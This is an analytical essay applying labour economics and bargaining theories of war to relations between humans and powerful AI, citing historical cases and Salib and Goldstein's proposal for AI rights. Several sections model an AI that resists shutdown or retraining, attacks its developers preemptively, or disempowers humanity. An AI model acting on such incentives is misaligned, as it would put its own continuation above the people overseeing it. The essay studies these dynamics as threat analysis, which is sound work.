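In the short run, AGI might multiply faster than the capital it works with. Each worker, human or artificial, would have less equipment, and wages would fall. Barnett notes that the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be very hard. But AGI could also help build the equipment and speed up research, so Barnett thinks wages could well rise for many years.

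Barnett's long-run argument depends on land and other resources in fixed supply. Suppose labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, while land stays fixed and has an exponent of 0.2 in the production function. The wage then falls to about a quarter of its old level unless technology improves about fourfold. Technology has improved fast enough to offset this effect since the Industrial Revolution, but Barnett argues that it cannot do so forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

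In an economy of humans, wages cannot stay below subsistence, because deaths make labour scarce again, which raises wages, as in Coles and Hammond's model. AGI removes this floor because, if a machine can do the same work with less energy than a human body uses, wages can fall to the machine's running costs.

Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will before 2125. He does not calculate these figures from the model. He also allows for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to hire people.

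### When full automation would raise wages

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Philip Trammell shows that the effect on wages depends heavily on the assumptions. In almost every economic model, full automation greatly increases output and greatly reduces the share that workers receive. The wage depends on both, so it can rise even as labour's share shrinks towards zero.

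The table gives worked examples of three of his formulas. *K* is the quantity of capital, adjusted for technology, and *L* is labour, which is always one unit. Wages can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| How machines and people produce | Wage when *K* = 1 | Wage when *K* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do everything but still help people a little: *Y* = (√*K* + √*L*)² | 2 | 101 |
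| Machines replace people perfectly: *Y* = *K* + *L* | 1 | 1 |
| Machines replace people perfectly and resources are scarce: *Y* = √(*K* + *L*) | 0.35 | 0.005 |

In the first row, labour's share of output falls from a half to about 1%, yet the wage rises fiftyfold.

A person may still be worth hiring even if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell argues that if the economy can expand without running short of anything, a kilowatt-hour will produce a lot of valuable goods, so its owner will be able to charge a lot for it. Cheap robots in one trade lower wages in that trade, but they lower wages across the whole economy in this way only if they also leave less for each other, for example by using up natural resources.

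Trammell expects the crowding to be weak unless the economy changes a great deal, because natural resources currently receive a small share of income. In Barnett's formula, if land had an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.2, thousandfold growth in labour and capital would cut the wage by less than a third, and millionfold growth would halve it.

Wages can also fall without crowding. Suppose some production uses machines alone and some uses people with tools. Investors move their money until it earns the same return in both. If the machines that work alone keep improving, investors stop buying tools for people, and people with fewer tools produce less. In a simple version where tools and people matter equally, doubling the productivity of those machines halves the wage. If production with people improves just as quickly, wages rise instead.

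Calculating a definite wage requires extra assumptions. Korinek and Suh estimated in 2024 that wages would settle at a low level if machines became perfect substitutes for people. Trammell objects that they got this result by holding one parameter of their formula fixed as machines approached perfect substitutability, and that holding a different one fixed would have been equally valid and given a different answer. He reports that Korinek agreed the choice had no particular justification.

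Barnett responded that these conditions for falling wages were almost the same as his own, and that he found them fairly plausible. Trammell replied that he might even be more pessimistic than Barnett, because investors might move capital away from tools that people use.

The cost of upkeep can change as well as wages. The formulas above contain only one kind of good, but people need food in particular, and growing food takes land. Barnett describes a future in which people's wages no longer buy enough food because so many AGIs are competing for land to run computers on. A worker in that world could afford more of most goods than today, but not enough food.

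People can survive on low wages if they have another income. Trammell expects most people to eventually live on interest from investments or on redistribution, which governments might expand because taxing robots would not make them work less. This income would have to cover almost all of people's upkeep, and a strong agent could seize the property it comes from.

### The replacement condition

Suppose a strong agent controls a person who produces *y* a year. Her upkeep costs *c* and guarding her costs *g*, so the agent clears *y* − *c* − *g*. If it kills her, it can give the resources she used to a replacement that produces *y*′ and costs *c*′ a year to run. Killing her costs *K* once, including any damage she does in resisting. (From here on, *K* means this cost and no longer capital.)

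With a discount factor of *d*, keeping her is worth

(*y* − *c* − *g*) / (1 − *d*),

while replacing her is worth

(*y*′ − *c*′) / (1 − *d*) − *K*.

Killing is therefore privately profitable if

(*y*′ − *c*′) − (*y* − *c* − *g*) > (1 − *d*)*K*.

The left side is what the agent gains each year by replacing her, and the right side is the cost of killing her, spread over all future years.

Suppose she produces 20, eats 10 and takes 2 to guard, leaving the agent 8. A machine would produce 30 and use 5 to run, leaving 25. With *d* = 0.95, the condition becomes 17 > 0.05*K*, so the agent gains by killing her if *K* is below 340. That threshold would be higher for a more patient agent.

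| Discount factor | Killing pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 85 |
| 0.95 | 340 |
| 0.99 | 1,700 |

Her work here is worth twice her upkeep, but she is still in danger because the replacement would yield more. A person whose work is worth less than her upkeep may be in no danger if she feeds herself from land that the agent does not want, because the agent can ignore her.

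The condition also applies only if the machine needs the land and energy she uses. If there is enough to spare, the agent can run the machine beside her and make a net 33 a year from the two of them, so it would lose by killing her. She is in danger when land and energy run short, or when it costs more to get new resources than to take hers.

An agent that is unsure how much the machine will yield has a reason to wait, because it cannot undo a killing. Suppose the machine is equally likely to yield 25 a year or 5, and killing costs 100. The average of 15 is more than the 8 it gets from her, and with *d* = 0.95 the agent gains 40 on average by killing her now. But if it can learn the true yield within a year, it does better to wait and kill her only if the yield is 25, which gains it 114 on average.

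Replacing people with machines also affects an agent that taxes free people instead of controlling their work. Thompson's condition for taxing was *d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*, where *S* is the first haul, *s* is each later haul and *T* is the tax. Machines on stolen land produce as much after the robbery as before, so *s* rises as machines improve, and the condition becomes harder to meet.

If *S* = 100, *T* = 30 and *s* = 40, the condition becomes 60*d* ≥ 70, which is impossible because the discount factor would have to be at least about 1.17. As with the woman's plot, once later hauls exceed the tax, people are unprotected however patient the agent is.

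All this suggests that people are safer when the strong find them useful and cannot easily replace them. History offers some ways to check.

### Sheep and tenants in the Scottish Highlands

Between about 1750 and 1860, landlords in the Scottish Highlands removed many tenants, often to make room for sheep. The National Library of Scotland's *1814-20* describes the Sutherland evictions as replacing "not very profitable" tenants with profitable sheep runs. According to *Scottish Highland Clearances (c. 1750–1860)*, debts had left many landlords short of money, and large sheep farms paid much higher rents.

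According to Undiscovered Scotland, a travel website, clan chiefs once measured their importance by the number of armed men they could raise. When that stopped mattering, they began to see a large population as a problem rather than their main asset. In the replacement condition, the tenants' *y* had fallen, and demand for wool then raised *y*′.

Landlords could not easily replace smallholders with sheep one family at a time. Flocks of Cheviot sheep were profitable only if they had more than a thousand animals (Edinburgh University Press, 2025), and they competed with the smallholders' own cattle and sheep. So even a tenant who reliably paid his rent could be in the way of a flock that needed the whole glen.

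The landlords evicted these people but did not set out to kill them. Eviction was enough to free the land, and killing carried legal risks. Patrick Sellar, who directed evictions in Sutherland, stood trial for culpable homicide in 1816, though the court acquitted him.

Some people at the time denied that landlords had to choose between tenants and income. Electric Scotland quotes a Colonel Stewart, who argued that landlords could have raised rents gradually, enlarged the farms and brought in sheep without emptying whole districts. He may have been right that tenants could pay "adequate rents", but a landlord who wanted the highest rent might still have preferred a sheep farmer.

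The Highland clearances support the claim that landowners will remove people when another use of the land pays better. Houston (1986) quotes the historian Eric Richards, who regarded the clearances as a regional variant of the enclosure movement, in which British landowners turned shared land into private farms.

These cases are weaker evidence that usefulness protects people. A good test would compare estates where tenants were worth a lot with otherwise similar estates where they were worth little. Landlords also varied widely, with some going to considerable trouble to resettle their tenants and others evicting them without concern for what happened next.

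### Oil and mass killing

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models mass killing as a calculated decision during a conflict. The model predicts that it is most likely in a polarized country that earns a lot from natural resources, where institutions limit how the winners can divide that income and labour productivity is low.

Killing becomes more likely when the group in power is limited in how unequally it can divide the income. As a simplified example, suppose a country earns 100 a year from oil and must give everyone an equal share. The group in power and the other group have 50 members each, so each group gets 50. If the group in power kills half of the other group, its own share rises to two thirds, which is about 17 more a year. If it could already keep all the oil money, the killings would bring it no extra oil income.

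A group that kills people loses the value of their work. If the group in power collects 1 a year in taxes from each member of the minority, it loses 25 a year by killing 25 of them, which is more than it gains, so it does better to let them live. If it collects only 0.4 from each, it loses 10 and is better off killing them, provided the killing itself takes few resources. A country that lives on oil has less to lose from killing workers, because its oil income doesn't depend on their work.

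Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions on data about countries and individual ethnic groups. They report that the data confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds, and of the model's other main factors.

This evidence comes closer to testing the replacement condition than the clearances do, because it compares many places and concerns killing. The pattern is what one would expect if usefulness protected people, but other differences between the countries could produce some of it. For example, oil money also pays for soldiers, and poor countries often have weak courts and police.

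### Jewish communities during the Black Death

The Black Death killed about 40% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352. Many Christians accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, studied 124 towns that had a Jewish community and for which they could estimate plague deaths. In 58 of these towns, Christians killed or expelled Jews.

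Jedwab and colleagues found that, over most of the range of plague mortality, persecution was less likely in towns where the plague killed a larger share of the people. An increase of 18.5 percentage points in mortality went with a fall of about 17 points in the probability of persecution. Their straight-line estimate implies a probability of 65% in a town that lost a fifth of its people and 29% in one that lost three fifths. A more flexible curve rises to about 80% at a mortality of 16%, then falls to zero as mortality reaches 80%.

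They explain this by two opposing effects. More deaths made people angrier at those they blamed. But the plague also wrecked trade and credit, which made moneylenders, merchants and doctors more valuable to the survivors, and many Jews worked in these jobs.

The link with mortality is probably causal. Before 1347, the towns that the plague would later hit hardest had been no more or less likely than others to persecute Jews. The spread of the disease also depended partly on chance, because infected ships bound for Genoa happened to stop at Messina in Sicily. The plague was deadlier in its early months, so Jedwab and colleagues could use a town's connections to Messina, after allowing for its connections to all other towns, to isolate differences in mortality that had little to do with local attitudes. The estimated effect rose from 0.9 to 1.6 points of persecution per point of mortality.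 When they used the month in which the plague arrived, it was 2.8.

It is harder to show that usefulness was the reason, because there are no records of what each community was worth to its neighbours during those months. Jedwab and colleagues therefore rely partly on ruling out other explanations.

- **Too few people left to attack anyone.** They removed the towns that lost half their people or more, and the effect was just as large in the remaining 101.
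- **People realized that Jews were dying too.** The pope made this point in a decree of September 1348. In the sample, 16 persecutions had happened by then and 42 came afterwards, so the argument seems to have convinced few people.

Among towns with similar death rates, persecution was less likely where Jews lent money or provided services to traders. But beliefs mattered too. High mortality protected Jews less in towns near places where people had earlier accused them of ritual murder, and in towns that the plague reached around Christmas or Easter, when Christians traditionally blamed Jews for the death of Jesus.

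This is the strongest of the three studies, and it suggests that usefulness lowered the risk. Still, almost half the communities were attacked or expelled. Lending money could also give a debtor a motive to kill his lender, since he might then escape the debt.

Who benefited from a Jewish community also affected whether it survived. In Regensburg, princes and merchants borrowed heavily from Jewish lenders, and the community survived. In Strasbourg, the city council at first protected the Jews, who were important to the local economy, but craft guild members saw them as competitors. When the council fell, the new government destroyed the community as one of its first acts.

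Becker and Pascali's work on Germany before and after the Reformation, which Jedwab and colleagues also discuss, comes closer to testing replacement directly. Persecution became more frequent where Protestantism brought Christian moneylenders into competition with Jewish ones.

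## Why two sides may fight when a deal would leave both better off

Under the replacement condition, the person has no say in whether she lives. But if killing her is costly, she can offer the agent part of what it would save by sparing her, as the woman with the plot could when killing her cost 12 a year. Why would two sides fail to make such a deal?

Political scientists ask the same question about wars. Fighting destroys lives and property, so it leaves less to divide. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that an explanation of war between rational opponents has to show what stopped them from finding a deal that both preferred, not only that one side expected to gain by fighting.

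### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 if they agree on how. If they don't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range.

More generally, let *p* be the strong agent's chance of winning, *a* its cost of fighting and *b* the weak side's cost, with both costs measured as shares of the prize. Fighting is worth *p* − *a* to the agent and 1 − *p* − *b* to the weak side. Both prefer peace if the agent's share lies between

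*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

The width of this range is *a* + *b*, so a costlier fight leaves more room for a deal.

Suppose the agent would win with probability 0.97, and each side would lose 0.02 of the disputed value by fighting. The agent accepts any deal that gives it at least 0.95 of that value. The weak side can expect only 0.01 from fighting, and a deal lets it keep at most 0.05.

Now suppose the weak side needs 0.08 to survive. The agent would have to settle for 0.92, when it can get 0.95 by fighting, so no deal that both would accept keeps the weak side alive. If *u* is what the weak side needs, a deal can save it only if

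*u* ≤ 1 − *p* + *a*.

With *p* at 0.97, the agent's cost of fighting would have to be at least 0.05 for the weak side to survive. The weak side could also survive by doing useful work. If that work added 0.04 to the total, the agent could leave it 0.09 and keep 0.95.

Fearon concludes that rational opponents always have some deal they both prefer to fighting, but he assumes, among other things, that neither side likes to gamble over the prize. Each would rather have half of it for certain than an even chance of all or nothing. He compares a leader who doesn't fit this assumption to a compulsive gambler. But if people would die with only 5% of the prize, they lose nothing by fighting for all of it, even with a 3% chance of winning.

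*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when the sides like to gamble or cannot divide the prize. Here, for example, the two sides could draw lots, giving the weak side a 60% chance of getting 0.08 and a 40% chance of getting nothing. The agent would get 0.952 on average, slightly more than by fighting, and the weak side's chance of survival would rise from 3% to 60%. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

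After the draw, whichever side loses does better to fight than to keep the deal, which would require the weak side to starve or the agent to hand over 0.08. Powell therefore counts disputes over indivisible things as cases where the sides cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

### Hidden strength

If both people in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split could give them both that much. Fearon argues that rational opponents with the same information should agree on the odds, so a disagreement must come from something one side knows and the other doesn't. They could avoid the fight by sharing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating their own strength.

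Suppose a strong agent thinks people are equally likely to have a 3% or a 20% chance of beating it, and each side would lose 0.02 by fighting. People who know their chance is 3% will accept 0.01, but those who know it is 20% will refuse anything below 0.18.

| The agent offers | If people are weak | If people are stronger | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | They accept, and it gets 0.99 | They fight, and it gets 0.78 | 0.885 |
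| 0.18 | They accept, and it gets 0.82 | They accept, and it gets 0.82 | 0.82 |

The agent makes the low offer and accepts an even chance of a fight. If people are stronger, both sides would have preferred a deal that gave people 0.20. Stronger people could announce their strength, but weak people would make the same claim. Fearon proves for a similar model that letting one side talk first doesn't change the other side's demand or the risk of war.

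In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about both armies. It could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts and explaining its plans would have helped them prepare.

Powell doubts that hidden information can explain every war. In long civil wars, both sides usually know each other's strength after a few years, yet they keep fighting. Britain went to war in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to give him that much. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, which limits what any such theory can predict and makes explaining a particular war much like explaining why a coin landed heads.

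### Promises that neither side can make

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if a deal would give one of them a reason to break it later. This is called a commitment problem.

Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do so.

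When striking first gives an advantage, there may be no deal that keeps both sides from attacking. Suppose an agent would win with probability 0.9 if it attacked first and 0.6 if people did, and fighting would lose each side 0.05 of the value of what they are dividing. A deal would have to give the agent at least 0.85 of the total to keep it from attacking, and people at least 0.35 to keep them from attacking. These shares add up to 1.2, which is more than there is to divide. In general, no peaceful division is stable if the advantage of striking first, here 0.3, is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 0.1.

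Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself. The powers that fought in 1914 had been at peace with the same weapons before July of that year. He thinks such an advantage does more harm by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

### When one side is growing stronger

A side that expects to become weaker relative to its rival may attack early, even if striking first brings no advantage. Suppose people and an AI divide a prize worth 1 every year, and the winner of a war would keep all of it forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. Each side would lose a one-time amount of 1 by fighting. The AI would win with probability 0.3 today but 0.6 from next year onwards.

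1. Next year, fighting will be worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to people. The AI can therefore demand so much that they keep only 0.3 a year, which is also worth 3.
2. Seen from today, that future income is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Even if the AI gives people the entire prize this year, peace is worth only 3.7 to them.
3. Fighting today is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

So people attack now. Yet both sides would prefer a permanent peace in which people kept 0.65 a year. That peace is worth 6.5 to people and 3.5 to the AI. The AI can expect only 2 from a war today, so it would promise this peace, but next year it could demand more and people would have to give in.

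Write *p*₁ for the rising side's chance of winning now, *p*₂ for its chance next year, *d* for the discount factor and *b* for the declining side's cost of war. In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks if

*dp*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − *d*)².

In the example, the left side is 0.24 and the right side is 0.01. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.33, peace would be worth up to 6.13 to people, slightly more than war, and the AI could avert war by giving them this year's whole prize. The danger comes from large, fast growth in the AI's power. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power also explain the first-strike problem and disputes over things that confer power.

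According to Fearon, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear an attack. He thinks this contributed to the First World War, since German leaders worried about Russia's growing army and Russia could not credibly promise to stay restrained in the Balkans once it was stronger. A rising power can sometimes prevent such an attack by giving up or limiting the sources of its new strength.

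An AI can also be the declining side. If it expects its developers to restrain or replace it soon, it has a reason to act before they do.

A side may fight rather than make a concession that would strengthen its opponent. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Fearon adds that such fears lead to war only if even the smallest possible concession would greatly change the odds of winning. By the same reasoning, paying an AI in computer chips may be safer in many small amounts than in one large one.

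Powell also describes how war can occur without any change in strength, because peace can be expensive if each side has to guard against the other forever. Suppose an agent spends 0.04 a year on guarding against people. With a discount factor of 0.95, that spending is worth 0.8 today, so the agent would accept a one-time fight with an expected cost of 0.5. In *The Causes of War*, Slantchev (2005) lists these costs of peace as a separate explanation for war.

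### Why a ruler cannot sell his power

If the Coase theorem applied to politics, subjects would buy out a ruler whose taxes harmed them more than they benefited him. In the earlier tax example, paying him 30 a year to step down would leave both sides better off.

*Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu 2003) explains why deals fail when a ruler agrees to give up power in return for payment. No court can make both sides keep the contract. If the ruler stays in power, he can take the payment and go on taxing. If he steps down first, his former subjects have no reason to keep paying, and he can no longer make them.

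An AI would be in the same position. It might prefer a guaranteed income to the expense of controlling people, but disarming would remove its means of collecting that income.

### A game between people and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. They set aside AIs that people can easily switch off and AIs powerful enough to defeat humanity without risk.

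Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI that uses computing power for its own goals. The AI can expect this, so it has reason to resist. Since governments would probably help the company, the AI also has reason to disempower people in general. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks, aiming to disempower the other for good, or leaves the other alone.

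| What happens | AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only the AI attacks | 5,000 | 0 |
| Only people attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order is based on the assumptions that the winner takes the loser's resources, fighting destroys some of them, attacking is better than defending, and mutual attacks do the most damage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, but they choose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

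Threatening to punish the AI would not help, since it already expects to be shut down. Giving it a few basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, might help, even if people could still make it work for them. In one version, the AI gets 1,500 if it obeys and 1,000 if it attacks, so peace holds, but on poor terms for the AI, since people get 3,500 from its work.

This solution is fragile. If a lone attacker gained only 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of the 3,999 to make it obey. They would then have less than 2,999 left and would do better to leave the AI alone, in which case it would attack. People also give up something by granting basic protections, so the AI has reason to expect that they will eventually withdraw them.

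### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein propose to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, as corporations already can. An AI and humanity could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps nobody to sue. But courts could enforce smaller, ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time.

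In one model of a single sale between a person and an AI, each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. Without courts, a side that cheats while the other keeps the bargain gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so no trade takes place. If courts award damages, cheating yields only 2, so both sides keep the bargain. The AI also needs property rights, since otherwise someone could confiscate its earnings. And it needs the right to sue for harm, because people who could freely destroy it could make threats instead of offers.

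A sale is worth much less than winning a war, but the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 sales, each has earned over 5,000, more than it would have gained by winning.

In Salib and Goldstein's game, peace can last because trade is eventually worth more than anything the victor could seize. The usual argument for cooperation in repeated games is instead that each side behaves well because the other could retaliate. Fearon points out that repetition cannot help the gunslingers, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

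The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more sales were needed, but there may be no number of sales that is enough. An endless series of sales is worth 3 / (1 − *d*), where *d* is the discount factor from one sale to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. That condition is easy to meet with one sale a day, when it requires a yearly discount factor above about 0.80, but close to impossible to meet with one sale a year. The figures 3 and 5,000 are only illustrations, but trade does have to be large and frequent compared with what an attacker could take.

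Even when trade is worth enough to make peace possible, a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking too. If future trade is worth *V* to each side, a side prefers peace only if it thinks the probability that the other will keep the peace is at least 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000). This threshold is 91% at *V* = 5,100 and 17% at *V* = 10,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs rights would also help with this problem, by signalling that people intend to trade.

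They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern groups of people who could go on being useful to one another, so they provide little evidence about an agent that may soon be able to replace its trading partner.

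### What the proposal depends on

Salib and Goldstein accept that their solution fails if people have nothing left to sell. An AI might at first buy resources from people, but once it has the resources it wants, it has reason to keep trading only if human labour is worth something to it.

They think comparative advantage could keep human labour valuable for a long time, depending on what the AI is short of. If it lacks computer chips, it may hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to live. If it lacks energy, people use up energy it wants, so it would do better to take the power supply and let them starve. A more capable AI could perhaps end the energy shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors. But it could also build robots to maintain its servers, which would give it less reason to hire people.

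The end of demand for labour could lead to fighting before it arrives. Suppose both sides know which sale will be the last. At that point, neither has anything left to gain from peace, so each attacks. Expecting this, each has reason to attack one sale earlier, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein note that their result depends on a game with no fixed end. An uncertain end date prevents this chain of reasoning, but the chance that trade will stop still lowers the value of peace.

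Another objection is that a strong agent obeys the law only while it wants to. Salib and Goldstein reply that law still guides judges, police and companies. A judge will not enforce an AI's contract if the law treats the AI as property, even if enforcing it would be sensible. This is a good reason to think legal rights could make people's promises to an AI more believable. It is a weaker reason to believe the AI's promises to people, because those depend on the AI continuing to gain from trade once it can overpower the courts.

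The model also treats humanity as one player and AI as another. Salib and Goldstein defend this as standard practice in models of war. They add that the first human-level AI might act as a single player, since its copies could share the same goals and its arrival might discourage investment in rivals. The assumption is harder to defend for people. Salib and Goldstein say themselves that a company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation. A company might therefore start a fight that humanity as a whole would rather avoid.

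Trade could make AIs rich enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein would withdraw an AI's rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny it the right to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private. Fearon's model supports these limits, because slower growth in the AI's power gives people less reason to attack early, and better information about its abilities makes a miscalculation less likely. But computing power, the payment an AI would most want, would also make it stronger.

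### Peace on bad terms

A deal can be better for both sides than war and still leave people with very little. With a 97% chance of victory, the strong agent would leave the weak side at most 0.05. If it can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, it would offer barely more than 0.01, which is what fighting is worth to the weak side.

In Salib and Goldstein's example of basic protections, the AI obeys because obedience is slightly better for it than war, and people take most of what it produces. If AIs became the stronger side, people could be in that position. Contract rights would not necessarily improve the weaker side's terms, because a contract is voluntary only in the sense that the weaker side prefers it to the alternative, and the stronger side has a large influence on the alternative.

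People who expect to lose power therefore have reason to care about more than avoiding a fight. They might do better by settling terms early, while they are still strong, but only if something will hold the AI to those terms later. They might also do better by not building such an AI. Salib and Goldstein say a ban on these systems until they can be made safe might be wise, but they doubt governments could agree on one and carry it out.

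### Treaties and battles in North America

Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) uses a similar model to explain why white Americans sometimes bought land from Native Americans and sometimes took it by force. It compares the numbers of treaties and battles over the nineteenth century. Treaties were common in the early decades, and battles became far more frequent after the middle of the century.

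The settlers' growing strength cannot fully explain why they fought for land instead of buying it. In the bargaining model, a stronger buyer should pay less for land, but both sides should still prefer a cheap sale to a battle. Anderson and McChesney emphasize that settlers who relied on a local militia risked their own lives and money. Once the country had a larger standing army, taxpayers elsewhere bore much of the cost, and officers and officials could gain from a campaign.

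A deal may be impossible if the people who decide on war gain from the fighting while others bear the losses. In the earlier example, where all the land is worth 1, an agent with a 97% chance of winning leaves the weak side at most 0.05 if it loses 0.02 by fighting. If others bear that loss, it leaves at most 0.03. If those who decide also gain 0.05 from the fighting itself, they value war at 1.02, which is more than all the land, so no division of it would satisfy them. Fearon recognizes this explanation of war but leaves it aside because his model treats each state as a single actor.

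The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Congress ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871, so the number of treaties had to fall to zero whatever each side stood to lose by fighting. The army also grew while settlers were moving onto the Great Plains, railways were spreading and the buffalo were disappearing, and any of these could have led to more battles. A count of treaties also doesn't show how freely the tribes signed them. Many gave up land because they expected to lose it anyway, which is what the model predicts when one side is much stronger.

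## One strong agent facing many people

In Salib and Goldstein's game, humanity is a single player, while under the replacement condition, each person faces the strong agent alone. A real population is somewhere in between, because its members can act together but often don't. A person's value to the agent, the threats she can make and the resources needed to control her all depend on how many others there are, so working out how much the agent gains by keeping a typical person and multiplying by the number of people gives wrong results.

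### The average person and the last one

Suppose a ruler owns land on which *n* people produce 20√*n* units a year. Each extra person adds less than the one before, because they all share the same land. Everyone needs 1 unit a year for upkeep, and the ruler takes the rest.

| People | Output | Average per person | Added by the last person | Ruler's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 4 | 2 | 75 |
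| 100 | 200 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 225 | 300 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 75 |
| 484 | 440 | 0.91 | 0.45 | −44 |

The ruler does best with 100 people, where the last person produces exactly what she eats. With 225 people, if one person left, output would fall by only 0.67 and the ruler would save 1 in upkeep. A calculation based on a representative person would wrongly imply that he should keep all 225, because the average person produces a third more than she eats.

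The shortcut can also make people look less useful than they are. With 484 people, the average person produces less than her upkeep, so a ruler using the shortcut would conclude that he should get rid of everyone. Doing so would give up the 100 a year he could have with 100 people.

Whether a ruler with 225 people would kill any of them depends on how much he loses by each killing. If he loses 5 and his discount factor is 0.95, the loss in the replacement condition is equivalent to 0.25 a year. He then gains by killing people until about 178 are left, when the last person adds 0.75. If he loses less by driving people away, as the Highland landlords did, he will remove more people. The 225 people in this example are identical, so no particular person is the last one, and all of them are at risk.

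As in Coles and Hammond's model, dividing the land equally would save everyone, because each person would receive 0.67 in rent on top of a market wage of 0.67.

The ruler would lose 0.67 units of output if any one of the 225 people stopped working. Those individual losses add up to 150, but he would lose 300 if everyone stopped at once. People who can act together therefore have a much stronger threat than the same people acting separately.

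### How a ruler can cheat traders a few at a time

Rulers could seize the goods of medieval merchants who traded abroad, or let a mob do it. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that merchant guilds emerged because they let rulers make believable promises of security. Greif later retold the argument in a book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

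A merchant's main threat was to stay away and stop paying taxes, since attacking a distant port was usually too expensive and risky. This threat is serious when there are few merchants. But each new merchant adds less to the total value of trade than the one before, and at the efficient volume, where that total is highest, the last one adds nothing.

In an invented example, *x* traders bring a city trade worth *x*(200 − *x*) a year, which peaks at 10,000 with 100 traders. The city collects 10% of this in tax and spends 4% on protecting the traders, so at the peak it keeps 600 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, a yearly loss that starts next year and continues forever is worth nine times the yearly amount today.

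If the city leaves 5 traders unprotected, it saves 20 this year. Those 5 never come back, but the other 95 still bring in 9,975 a year, so the city loses only 1.50 a year, worth 13.50 today. The city therefore gains 6.50 by cheating the 5.

Greif and his co-authors prove that when trade is at its efficient volume, a ruler can always profit from some cheating if only the victims stop trading with the ruler. This is true however patient the ruler is. Patience makes the ruler care more about future losses, but those losses are almost zero because losing a few traders at that volume hardly reduces trade.

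If each victim persuaded one friend to stay away too, the city could still profit from cheating a single trader, because it would save 4 and lose about 2. With two friends per victim, it would lose almost 5 and would stop cheating. The chapter proves that no fixed number of friends is enough, but the proof treats each trader as vanishingly small. With 100 traders, two friends per victim would be enough.

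A guild can tell every trader about an abuse and call on all of them to stay away. The city would then lose the whole 600 a year, worth 5,400 today. The guild may miss some abuses, and the model assumes only that its chance of noticing is at least as large as the share of traders cheated. If the city cheats 5 traders out of 100, it saves 20 but faces at least a 5% chance of losing 5,400, an expected loss of at least 270.

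More generally, let *t* be the tax rate, *h* the cost of protection as a share of the value of trade, and *d* the discount factor. The threat of a full boycott keeps the city honest if

*h* ≤ *d*(*t* − *h*) / (1 − *d*).

Here the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.54. When everyone leaves together, the city has to consider the average trader's value to it instead of the last trader's.

### Why traders break boycotts

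Traders who boycott a city have a reason to break the boycott. Once most of them have left, each one who returns is valuable to the city again, so it has good reason to treat him well and can offer him a better deal than before.

In the example, the city could credibly promise to protect up to 96 traders during a boycott, because cheating even one of them would cost it more than it saved. If 96 traders went back, trade would fall only slightly, from 10,000 to 9,984. A boycott that nobody enforced would therefore be almost no threat to the city.

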